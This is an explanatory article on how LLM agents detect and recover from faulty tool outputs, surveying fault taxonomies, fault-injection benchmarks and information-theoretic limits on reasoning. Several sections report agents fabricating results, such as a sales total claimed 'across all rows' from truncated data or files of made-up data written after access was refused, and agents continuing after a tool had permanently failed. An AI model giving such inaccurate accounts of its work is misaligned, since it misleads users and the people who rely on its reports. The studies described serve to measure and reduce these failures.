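# Error correction in LLM agents when tools or the environment supply the error

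## How an agent learns about its environment and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that receives a text and writes a continuation of it. An LLM agent connects this model to software that carries out some of what the model writes, so the agent can search the web, query a database, edit files or make a payment. The programs the agent can use are its tools. Many are application programming interfaces (APIs), which are services that answer structured requests from other software. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls, builds its context (the text the model receives) and determines when the run ends.

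An agent gets most of its information about a task from its tools. If a tool returns something false, the model can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion. Error correction here means discovering that a tool's output was wrong and replacing it, preferably before the agent has acted on it.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. The model reads the user's task and writes either an answer or a request for an action, such as a search with certain terms. The harness, not the model, runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle in the company's coding agent, where it repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Anthropic documents the same stopping rule for agents built on its models.

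Whatever a tool or the environment returns after an action is an observation: a number, a web page, an error message. The task together with all actions and observations so far is the history. In a notation close to that of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, the history after t steps is

Hₜ = (task, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

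where a₁ is the first action, o₁ the observation that followed it, and so on. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only Hₜ to reason from when it chooses the next action.

The environment has a true state, such as the actual contents of a database or the actual balance of an account. The agent cannot see this state directly and relies on observations, which depend on the service's code, the network, and sometimes a program that converts web pages to plain text. An observation may also come from a stored copy of an older reply. If all of these work, the observation accurately reports a small part of the state, but if one fails, the report differs from the state. The model can check an observation only against other observations or what it remembers from training.

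Some actions only read the environment, and others change it. Wang and colleagues build their system around this difference, because a mistaken read doesn't change the environment, while editing the agent's history can't withdraw a submitted order. A false observation is therefore easiest to correct while the agent is still only reading.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing had terms for such problems long before LLMs existed. The standard reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. For an agent, the error is the wrong state or belief that a fault produces, and the failure is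 the wrong result that the agent delivers.

Suppose a railway's website still shows last year's timetable. The outdated page is the fault. An agent reads it and concludes that the last train leaves at 23:10, which is an error. The failure comes when the agent gives that time to the user. The agent might still avoid the failure by consulting a second timetable before it answers, or the task might turn out not to depend on the last train. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, and error correction has to happen between the two. They also call a fault dormant until it produces an error, so the old timetable may lie dormant on the website for months without harming anyone.

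Whether an event is called a failure or an external fault depends on which system one is describing. The wrong timetable is a failure of the railway's system, caused by a fault there (somebody forgot to upload the new file), but for the agent it is an external fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and treats a failure of the tool's server as an external fault for the agent. If a second agent relies on the first agent's answer and that answer is wrong, the error is in turn an external fault for the second agent.

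According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault causes an error only if the system also has a vulnerability, an internal weakness that lets the fault do harm. In an agent, the obvious candidate is a tendency to accept whatever a tool returns.

### Faults in the model and faults in what it receives

Some faults lie in the model, which may choose a bad plan, misread a page, or write a malformed call. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for analysing failed runs that distinguishes several kinds of model fault, including wrong decisions made with adequate information, fabricated facts, and observations that the model misread or dropped. It separates these from faults in the tool interface, the environment, and the task description.

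The environment can often correct a model's mistakes. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sends a calculator the expression "15 x 58", although the calculator expects an asterisk for multiplication. The calculator returns an error message, and the model rewrites the expression. Similarly, a coding agent that writes a faulty program can discover the fault by running a test. In both cases the observation is right and the model's belief is wrong, so the model improves by deferring to the observation.

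Sun and colleagues contrast the first case with one in which the expression is correct but the calculator is broken and returns a wrong number without an error message. Deferring to the calculator, which helped the agent correct its own mistake in the first case, now leads it away from the correct answer. The agent cannot always tell which case it is in, because a result that clashes with its expectation is evidence that either the expectation or the tool is wrong.

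Besides a broken tool, a stale web page or text planted by an attacker can give an agent false information. A reply may also get lost. If an agent orders a payment and the bank carries it out, but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may conclude that nothing happened and pay again. In terms that Iannillo and colleagues take from dependable computing, the lost confirmation is a timing failure (the result came late or never), whereas the broken calculator shows a content failure (the result came and was wrong). Missing information is a milder problem. A household robot that has not yet opened the right cupboard can get the observation it lacks by looking further.

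Errors caused by wrong documentation are harder to attribute, because the documentation leads the model to write a bad call, which then looks like the model's own mistake. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial APIs, argues that the model is not to blame. A model may ask for a "vice_president" where the service accepts only "vp", and if nothing in the published description rules out the first term, the model "has done nothing wrong". This is debatable, since a more cautious agent might have tested the service's vocabulary first. For error correction, though, blame matters less than how the service responds. If it rejects the unknown term with a clear message, the model can repair the call. If it accepts the call and answers a different question, both the documentation and the reply have misled the model.

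### Announced and silent, transient and persistent

How an agent can respond to a fault in its tools depends first on whether it can see the fault. An announced fault comes with a signal, such as an error code or a timeout, while a silent fault produces output that looks like a successful result. Web services attach a status code to each reply, for example 200 for success and 403 for a forbidden request, and a silent fault typically arrives with a 200. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes failures an agent can read from failures it must infer. *AgentCheck* (2026), a testing tool for agents, includes faults without an error code, such as an outdated value, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. An empty result is especially hard to recognize as a fault because it is also the correct reply when nothing matches.

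The word "silent" has a second meaning in the older literature. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure silent when the system delivers no service at all, and they use "signaled" and "unsignaled" for what are called announced and silent faults here. A reply that never arrives usually counts as an announced fault here, because the harness eventually stops waiting and passes a timeout notice to the model.

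Faults also differ in whether they last. A transient fault clears when the agent repeats the call, while a persistent fault returns every time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, similarly classifies faults by whether a retry can succeed. A delay during a traffic spike will pass, but if an account is suspended, every retry will fail. The two distinctions are independent, so they give four combinations.

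| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | A weather service times out during a rush of requests and answers normally a minute later. | A library database refuses every request with a "forbidden" error because the subscription has lapsed. |
| **Silent** | A reply breaks off after 20 of 30 records but still looks like a complete list. The next call returns all 30. | A search service ignores one of the user's filters and returns too many results, with a success code, every time. |

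For the weather service, the agent only needs to repeat the call. The agent cannot fix the library database, but it knows that it lacks an answer and can look for another source or tell the user. With the truncated list, a second call would return a different result and expose the fault, but nothing prompts the agent to make one. The ignored filter is the worst of the four because repeating the search returns the same wrong results, and an unwary agent may take the agreement as confirmation.

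Real faults do not always fit the grid. Iannillo and colleagues add an intermittent class, in which a service alternates between bursts of good and bad behaviour, so an immediate retry may fail when a later one would succeed. Public services produce silent faults in response to ordinary mistakes.

### Fault injection

Researchers mostly study how agents respond to faults by creating the faults themselves. In a fault injection experiment, they deliberately corrupt a tool's output at a known point and observe what the agent does. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which applies the method to messages between agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The method began with simulated faults in processors and memory and later spread to networked software. For agents, the injector often sits between the agent and the tool.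 The one that Iannillo and colleagues built intercepts each call and follows a preset schedule to pass on the real reply, alter it, delay it, replace it with an error message or withhold it. It logs every fault and requires no changes to the agent or the tool. The experimenter knows what the correct reply would have been and can run the same task with and without the fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its schedules from shared random seeds, so that researchers can test competing methods on matched faults.

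Fault injection tests only the faults that somebody thought of. Li and colleagues complain that earlier robustness tests injected a mix of faults that nobody had measured in real services, and that one such test omitted the discarded filter. Iannillo and colleagues improved on this by taking their mix from problem reports on public tool servers, although they concede that such reports over-represent persistent faults that developers can reproduce. Results from injected faults are therefore better evidence of how an agent behaves after a given fault than of how often it will go wrong in use.

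### A catalogue that returns the wrong count

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) introduces a test catalogue whose faults are silent and persistent. A simplified version shows the problem in a single step.

A research institute keeps a catalogue of tissue samples. It holds 120 human samples, 30 of them from lung. A user asks an agent how many human lung samples there are. The catalogue's documentation lists two filters, "species" and "organ", but in the service's code the second filter has the name "tissue". The agent follows the documentation and asks for a count with species = human and organ = lung. The service does not recognise "organ", ignores it, and counts everything that matches the first filter. It reports success and returns 120. The history is now

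H₁ = (how many human lung samples?, count with species = human and organ = lung, 120)

The fault is the wrong name in the documentation, which does harm only because the service accepts unrecognized names. The error is the agent's belief that the catalogue holds 120 human lung samples. If the agent reports that number, the failure is an answer four times the true count, and a scientist may plan a study around 90 lung samples that do not exist.

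The reply contains only a count, so the agent cannot scan a list of records and notice samples from liver or skin. Dip and colleagues deliberately designed their catalogue to return only counts, and they point out that real services for counting records do the same. The count of 120 is plausible, and repeating the call will return the same number.

Commercial services behave like this too. Li and colleagues queried a people-search service that expects a range of company sizes in the form "51,200", with a comma. When they wrote "51-200", the service reported success and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter. They consider this more dangerous than an empty result, which a careful reader would at least find suspicious.

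In the catalogue example, the agent understood the question, followed the documentation and read the reply correctly. If the service had applied both filters, the same request would have returned 30 and the answer would have been right. If the catalogue had really held 120 human lung samples, the history would have been identical to the one above. The agent therefore needs evidence beyond this history to find out whether the service applied both filters.

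## Faults that announce themselves and faults that do not

In 2024, Sun and colleagues drew attention to "silent" tool errors. Most earlier work on tool use had assumed that a correct call returns a correct result and that errors come with a message. To test cases where neither holds, the researchers generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave five language models each problem with a false calculator result. They made each result false by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign.

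The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the same models achieved without the tool. When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, which had less to gain, went from 86% to 89%. Sun and colleagues also asked the models to accept or reject each result. The larger models spotted most of the errors, even in problems they could not solve themselves, but the smaller ones, once warned, also rejected many correct results.

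Arithmetic is an easy case because a model can work out the answer without the tool. Agents mostly use tools for facts they cannot work out, in tasks where one wrong result feeds into several later steps.

### Obvious errors that agents miss

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ToolMaze, with 270 simulated tools modelled on real services. Each task is a graph in which the nodes are tool calls and the arrows carry the output of one call into the next. Zhu and colleagues construct the graph before writing the user's request, so they can list every sequence of calls that solves the task. The simplest tasks are a single chain with no alternatives. In others, the agent can replace one tool with an equivalent or must choose between routes of several tools. The hardest tasks combine several such choices.

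Each agent attempts the benchmark's 400 tasks once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are either announced or silent and either transient or persistent. Announced faults are error codes such as 503 ("service temporarily unavailable"). Silent faults are corrupted replies written by a language model, which was told to make the corruption obvious to anyone who read them. A tool might return a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, or a total of ten items next to an empty list. The agent succeeds if it repeats the call after a transient fault and finds another way to complete the task after a persistent one. If there is no other way, it has to stop and report the problem.

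Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two sets of instructions. The first did not mention faults. The second warned that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and told the agent to consider whether each result was coherent and to stop if a step proved impossible. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed, without the warning before each arrow and with it after.

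| Model | No fault | Announced, transient | Announced, persistent | Silent, transient | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 → 44 | 23 → 25 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 42 → 49 | 19 → 24 | 3 → 10 | 2 → 6 |

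Without the warning, none of these models completed more than 12% of the tasks with a silent fault, although the corruption was plainly visible. Whether a fault was transient or persistent mattered a great deal when it was announced, but little when it was silent. A second call would have returned clean data after a transient silent fault, but an agent that notices nothing wrong has no reason to make one.

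In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues describe recovery as a bottleneck that neither larger models nor prompting addresses. Their own results contradict the claim about prompting. The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success under silent transient faults from 7% to 43% and more than quadrupled that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It did little for MiniMax-M2.7, and no model came near its fault-free score under silent faults. In the body of the paper, they more accurately call the warning a partial mitigation.

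There are two reasons to expect less from such a warning in practice. Zhu and colleagues describe using it only in the faulted conditions, so the experiment does not measure how often a warned agent would discard good data, as the smaller models did with the calculator. The warning also suits the faults they injected. An agent told to check whether values are reasonable will catch a negative price, but a count of 120 lung samples looks reasonable even if it is wrong.

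The claim about model size rests on the study's six open-weight models (models whose developers publish the parameters). Zhu and colleagues compared success on fault-free tasks with the recovery rate, the share of runs with a fault in which the agent found a valid way to deal with it. For every tenfold increase in parameters, success rose by 17.85 percentage points, 3.66 times the 4.88-point rise in the recovery rate. Six models from four families are weak evidence for a trend, since the families differ in training as well as size. Still, Qwen3.5-397B did no better under silent faults than the 35-billion-parameter model in the same family, which suggests that size alone will not solve the problem.

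### Plausible data and invented answers

ToolMaze mainly measures whether an agent succeeds. How the agent fails also matters to a user, because "I could not read the file" does much less harm than a wrong figure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) separates these two kinds of failure. It tested agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had an alternative way to reach the answer. A judge model compared every final answer with the truth and labelled it correct, fabricated (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure (the agent reported that it could not get the data, or gave no result).

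Four models completed 2,100 runs under nine types of fault. Overall, 45.6% of the answers were correct, 17.3% were fabricated and 37.1% were honest failures, but the proportions depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
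| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

In one run with truncated data, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% figure for this fault is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired, for example when the reply had only one row.

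Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In their data, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the choice of model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small partly because a single run either ends in fabrication or doesn't, so even large differences between averages leave most of the variation unexplained. The models also differed a lot. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, in 25.9%. But even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data.

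A further experiment gives better evidence that the content of the reply is responsible. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same, and varied only the tool's reply. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (37% and 33%).

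The proposed explanation is "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. When a call failed visibly and the agent retried it three or more times, it fabricated in only 7.0% of cases and usually ended by admitting failure. These results do not fit the alternative explanation that agents fabricate out of something like desperation after many failed attempts.

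None of this shows that a retry would have helped. A call that returned truncated data did so every time it was repeated, and only 55 runs repeated the call more than once, too few for a comparison. Agents needed to notice the gap and get the data some other way, and an instruction to report missing data and never invent values did not help them do that. The instruction cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%. With truncated data, where an agent can believe it has all the rows and not realize it is inventing anything, the rate stayed about the same (38% without the instruction, 40% with it).

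### Silent faults in real services

Researchers created all of these faults. To see whether real services behave this way, Dip and colleagues examined 15 public research APIs, including databases of genes, molecules, publications and wildlife sightings. They sent each service a query without a filter, the same query with the correct filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name.

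Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one of the wrong names, reported success and returned exactly the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. A careful agent might question the number from ChEMBL but is unlikely to question the one from iNaturalist. The other five services rejected the unknown name with an error, so ignoring it silently is a design choice.

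Dip and colleagues also tried two other mistakes. Three services dropped a filter without notice when its value contained a typing error, such as a malformed date. Six of the 14 services they could test cut an oversized page of results short without giving an error. In total, 11 of the 15 services gave no error for at least one plausible mistake. This count does not measure how often an agent will run into the weakness, since an agent with accurate documentation may never send the wrong name.

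An agent that does send it often reports a wrong count. Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on nine of these services, using documentation with one filter name changed. The models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, but were correct in 92.1% of runs with the right documentation. Three recent OpenAI models did better, but still reported wrong counts in 57.8% of runs with the altered documentation.

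### When the agent knows that something failed

An agent doesn't have to detect a fault that comes with an error message, but it still has to respond correctly. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that announced faults were the most damaging kind. They added disturbances to existing benchmarks of interactive tasks and search questions and tested 24 models, whose accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Faulty tools did more harm than confusing users. Among five kinds of tool fault, outright execution failures lowered the average score most, to 0.31, while incomplete replies were relatively mild.

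This ranking is the reverse of ToolMaze's, and the design of the two benchmarks may explain some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues always corrupted a value that a later step needed, whereas an incomplete reply in AgentNoiseBench may have lacked something the task did not require. The results of Kaynar and colleagues suggest another explanation. They also found far fewer correct answers after a denied permission than after truncated data (6.6% against 39.5%), but most of the agents that failed after a denial reported the failure. An announced fault can therefore lower the success rate more than a silent one and still produce fewer false answers. Which kind is worse depends on whether a missing answer or a wrong one does more damage, and a success rate counts both as failures.

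Wang and colleagues also report that models with extended reasoning are no more robust than models without it, but their figures are mixed. On one interactive benchmark, faulty tools reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.71 to 0.48 without extended reasoning and from 0.73 to 0.57 with it. On search questions, GLM-4.6's score fell slightly more with reasoning than without it.

Many agents in ToolMaze failed even on transient announced faults, which need only a repeated call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points to such faults and regained nearly all of them when given the warning. The model could evidently retry but often did not without the warning.

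When an announced fault persists, the agent needs a backup plan. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55% of tasks in which it could replace the failed tool with an equivalent, and 23% of those in which it had to switch to a different route of several tools. When there was no alternative and the right response was to stop, it did so in only 6% of tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe one such run, in which a model continued with later steps that depended on the permanently failed tool. The warning, which explicitly permits stopping, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9% to 60% on the tasks with no alternative, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to 21%.

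An agent may also infer the wrong cause from an error message. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes early agents that decided their login credentials were invalid when the real cause was a mistake in their code or a missing software package. Such an agent will try to replace the credentials and leave the code alone. Conversely, if a broken server returns "invalid request" for a correct call, the model may assume the call was wrong and rewrite it.

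Sometimes an error message never reaches the model. In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) point out that a harness may shorten a long output and cut the lines that report a failed test. The model then sees no sign of the fault, even though the program reported it. Their harness returns the exit code and error text with every command, and cuts long outputs in the middle to keep the final test results. With it they matched or exceeded the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons, but the comparisons don't measure how much the clearer feedback contributed.

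### The same error in a different place

The position of an error message in the conversation can also change what an agent does. A chat model receives its history as messages labelled by origin, such as "user" or "tool", and an error normally arrives in a tool message. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, placed the same error in different positions. They tested temporary errors, where the model should repeat the call; fixable errors, where it should change the call; and unrecoverable errors, where it should stop and tell the user.

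In Woo and colleagues' first study, which tested six open-weight models, five repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases when the error message was in its usual place, and one of those five never did. When the researchers deleted the failed call from the history and described the failure in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always retried after temporary errors and corrected fixable ones.

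The deletion caused Llama models to keep calling tools after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.1-8B did not stop in any of 60 cases, even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." A second study therefore kept the failed call in the history and put the note in a new user message after it. Llama-3.3-70B had stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message and in 2% after the deletion. With the new placement, it stopped in every case. The two versions performed about equally for most other models, and no single placement was best for all.

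Woo and colleagues then built the second version into the software that runs the models and tested it on ToolMaze. Success under announced faults rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another benchmark, with 24 longer conversations, it made no measurable difference. The software inferred the kind of error from its wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's announced errors. A comparison system that was given the kind of every injected fault scored 17 to 19 points higher, even though it left its advice in the tool message. Accurate information about the fault therefore seems to matter at least as much as where the advice is placed.

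The technique also reduced fabrication in a small test with a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access and write the result to a file. With the ordinary error message, one model wrote a file of made-up data in two of six tasks and another did so in three of six. With the added note, both models reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Because the note contains instructions for the model, these experiments measure how well models follow advice about an error, not how well they diagnose one unaided.

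The advice can also be dangerous, because the note for temporary errors tells the model that a repeated call should succeed. If a payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, the model may pay twice. Woo and colleagues tested only tools where repeated calls were harmless or weren't measured, and they recommend leaving out the advice to retry unless the client can determine that a second call is safe.

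## What reasoning alone can and cannot recover

When a tool returns a false result without an error message, an agent can either reason again about the information it already has or check the environment again. Reasoning again uses fewer resources and changes nothing outside the agent, but it can reveal the mistake only if the false result conflicts with something in the history or in the model's background knowledge.

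### Two worlds with the same history

The argument that thinking has a hard limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model reasons only from its history and from what it learned in training.
2. Two different states of the world can produce the same history.
3. Further reasoning adds no observation to the history.
4. Therefore, no amount of reasoning can tell those two states apart.

In the catalogue example, the service ignored the organ filter and returned 120, the count of all human samples, instead of 30. If the catalogue instead held 200 human samples, 120 of them from lung, and the service applied both filters, the agent's history would be identical, but the reply of 120 would be correct.

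Suppose the chance that the service ignores the filter is 5% before the reply arrives, and that a reply of 120 is equally likely in both worlds. Bayes' rule then gives the chance after the reply:

P(ignored | 120) = 0.05p / (0.05p + 0.95p) = 0.05

Here p is the probability of the reply 120, which is the same in both worlds. It cancels, so the chance stays at 5%. The agent could reason at length about the catalogue and become more confident, but over many such cases it would still be wrong 5% of the time.

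The formal version is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, H the history, and R whatever the model writes after reading H. Since R depends on W only through H, the three form a chain W → H → R, and

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; H)

I(W; H) is the mutual information between W and H, the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality means that processing a report can lose information about the world but cannot add any. If the two catalogue worlds are the only candidates, the agent starts with about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about which one it is in. The history removes none of that uncertainty, so the reasoning can't either. Training also gives the model information about the world, but the inequality still holds if we treat that knowledge as fixed background and consider only what the history adds to it.

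Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use the inequality in a debate about whether models can improve themselves without outside data. They treat it as a limit on what computation can do. More computation can make the information in the inputs easier to use, but it can't add to it.

### How far the premises reach

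The first premise follows from the agent loop, but a model learns a great deal in training, and that knowledge often conflicts with a false result. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the equation x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and a corrupted solver that returned only the root 8. The model wrote that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions, factored the expression itself, and answered 3 and 8.

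Background knowledge can also help without settling the matter. If the institute mainly studies the brain, 120 lung samples would be surprising. Suppose this reply is three times as likely if the service ignored the filter as if it applied it. The probability that the service ignored the filter then rises from 5% to about 14%. An agent that overlooks this can improve its estimate by thinking more, but once it reaches 14%, it has used the information it has and further thought won't help.

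The second premise holds for some pairs of worlds and fails for others. Suppose the agent had asked earlier in the run how many human samples there were in total, and had also received 120. The filter could then have worked only if every human sample came from lung. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the chance that the service ignored the filter rises to 98%. The agent can detect this likely fault by comparing two numbers already in its history. The impossible values in ToolMaze, such as negative prices, are even easier to catch because a single reply can expose the fault. A longer history generally rules out more worlds, unless the same broken service supplied all of it.

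The third premise is true of reasoning itself, but reasoning can lead an agent to make a new observation. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared the work agents do at different levels of reasoning effort. As effort increased, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from information they already had, and more on retrieving, interpreting and verifying. In a small experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers hid an error message that a coding agent had already received. In all nine runs, the agent recovered the lost information by running another command and getting the same error again.

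An agent can also use reasoning to recognize that it doesn't know something. In the catalogue example, a careful agent could work out that the count would look the same if the service had ignored the filter. It could then tell the user so, or send another query to check whether the filter was applied. The argument shows only that the agent can't find the true count by reasoning alone.

The inequality also assumes an ideal reasoner. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that classical information theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power, so it explains little about what a limited observer gains by processing data. The product of two large primes determines both factors, so in the classical sense anyone who has the product has all the information about them, but finding them may take years of computation. Similarly, a language model with a long history may have the evidence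 without having worked out what follows from it.

Models can also lose track of evidence in a long text. Tran and Kiela used the inequality to argue that splitting a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents cannot beat giving it all to one. *PACE* (2026) points out that this result assumes the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. If it doesn't, rearranging the same information can improve the answer without violating the theorem.

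### Missing evidence and unused evidence

An agent may fail to correct an error because the evidence is not in its history, or because the evidence is there but the model did not use it. Better reasoning can help only in the second case. Both failures end in a wrong answer, but an experiment can tell them apart by controlling what the model sees.

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested whether models could recover from a planted error in shopping sums. A typical problem is to find the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, which is $46. Kwon planted a false subtotal of $27 for the pens, so the model arrived at $55. A new session then received only a short note from the first and a hint that the pens subtotal was wrong. Neither an 8-billion-parameter Llama model nor the much stronger Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right answer when the note kept the $55 total but left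 out the quantities and prices. Both recovered it in at least 99% of cases when a note of similar length kept the quantities and prices but left out the total.

The stronger model had no advantage when the note contained all of the information or none of it, but when the note contained part of it, the stronger model recovered the answer up to 46 percentage points more often. This fits the argument that capability is most useful when the evidence is incomplete but sufficient for a model that can piece it together.

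The note with the wrong total also led to more wrong answers than an empty note. With an empty note, both models always declined to answer. With the wrong total, Llama answered wrongly in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. A leftover conclusion looks like evidence, whereas a model can recognize that an empty note gives it nothing to go on.

Kwon also tested the small model with the whole conversation still in view. After the model had built on the false figure for eight turns, a general hint that something was wrong led to a correct answer in only 4% of cases, while a hint that identified which subtotal was wrong did so in 50%. The prices had been available throughout, so the model was failing to use evidence it already had.

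More thinking time does not reliably fix such failures. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), agents navigated mazes with switches. Extended thinking raised the number of solved mazes from 27 to 30 out of 45, whereas removing a description of the maze's state from the agents' input changed the number by 22. An agent that had never flipped a switch could not deduce its effect by thinking longer. But the agents also neglected evidence they had. A move that changed nothing was evidence that the agent's picture of the maze was wrong, yet Claude's median reasoning after such a move was 234 tokens (word fragments), compared with 579 after a move that made progress.

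Two other studies found little benefit from reasoning. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, on tasks where a tool failed once and then worked again. The reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but completed the task about as often as the ordinary models. The comparison is limited because the reasoning models could use only 2,048 thinking tokens, and a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

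### Giving the problem back

Kwon calls the quantities and prices in his notes a re-derivation basis, meaning information from which the model can compute the answer afresh. Re-derivability is the share of the needed information that an agent can rebuild from sources other than the faulty one. It is high for a sum whose terms are still in view and close to zero for the catalogue count, which exists only in the catalogue.

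Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, varied this quantity directly. They built a pipeline of four agents to solve mathematical word problems. The first agent extracts the relevant facts, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes and the fourth formats the answer. Each agent after the first normally sees only the previous agent's message, so that message plays the same role as a tool's output. They corrupted the first agent's message every time by inserting a false intermediate step and a wrong final answer. They then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents, starting with the one that received the corrupted message.

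The experiment used 120 problems on each of four small open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when none of the three later agents received the problem and when all three did.

| Model | No fault, problem hidden | Fault, problem hidden | Fault, problem shown | No fault, problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.8 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 80.8 |
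| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 58.3 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 38.3 |

Showing the problem raised accuracy under the fault by 23.3 to 39.2 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the first agent that saw it. With Qwen3-14B, the pipeline solved 25 of the 120 problems without this help. It solved another 43 when the second agent could see the problem and 7 more when the third could. Showing it to the fourth agent added none.

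To test whether including the problem helped only by making the prompt longer, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks, keeping the number of word slots the same. With every word blank, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 19.2%, about the same as without the problem. Its accuracy rose steadily as more words became visible, and the other models followed much the same pattern. With Phi-4, the fully blanked prompt was slightly longer than the readable one but gave far worse results, so length does not explain the gain.

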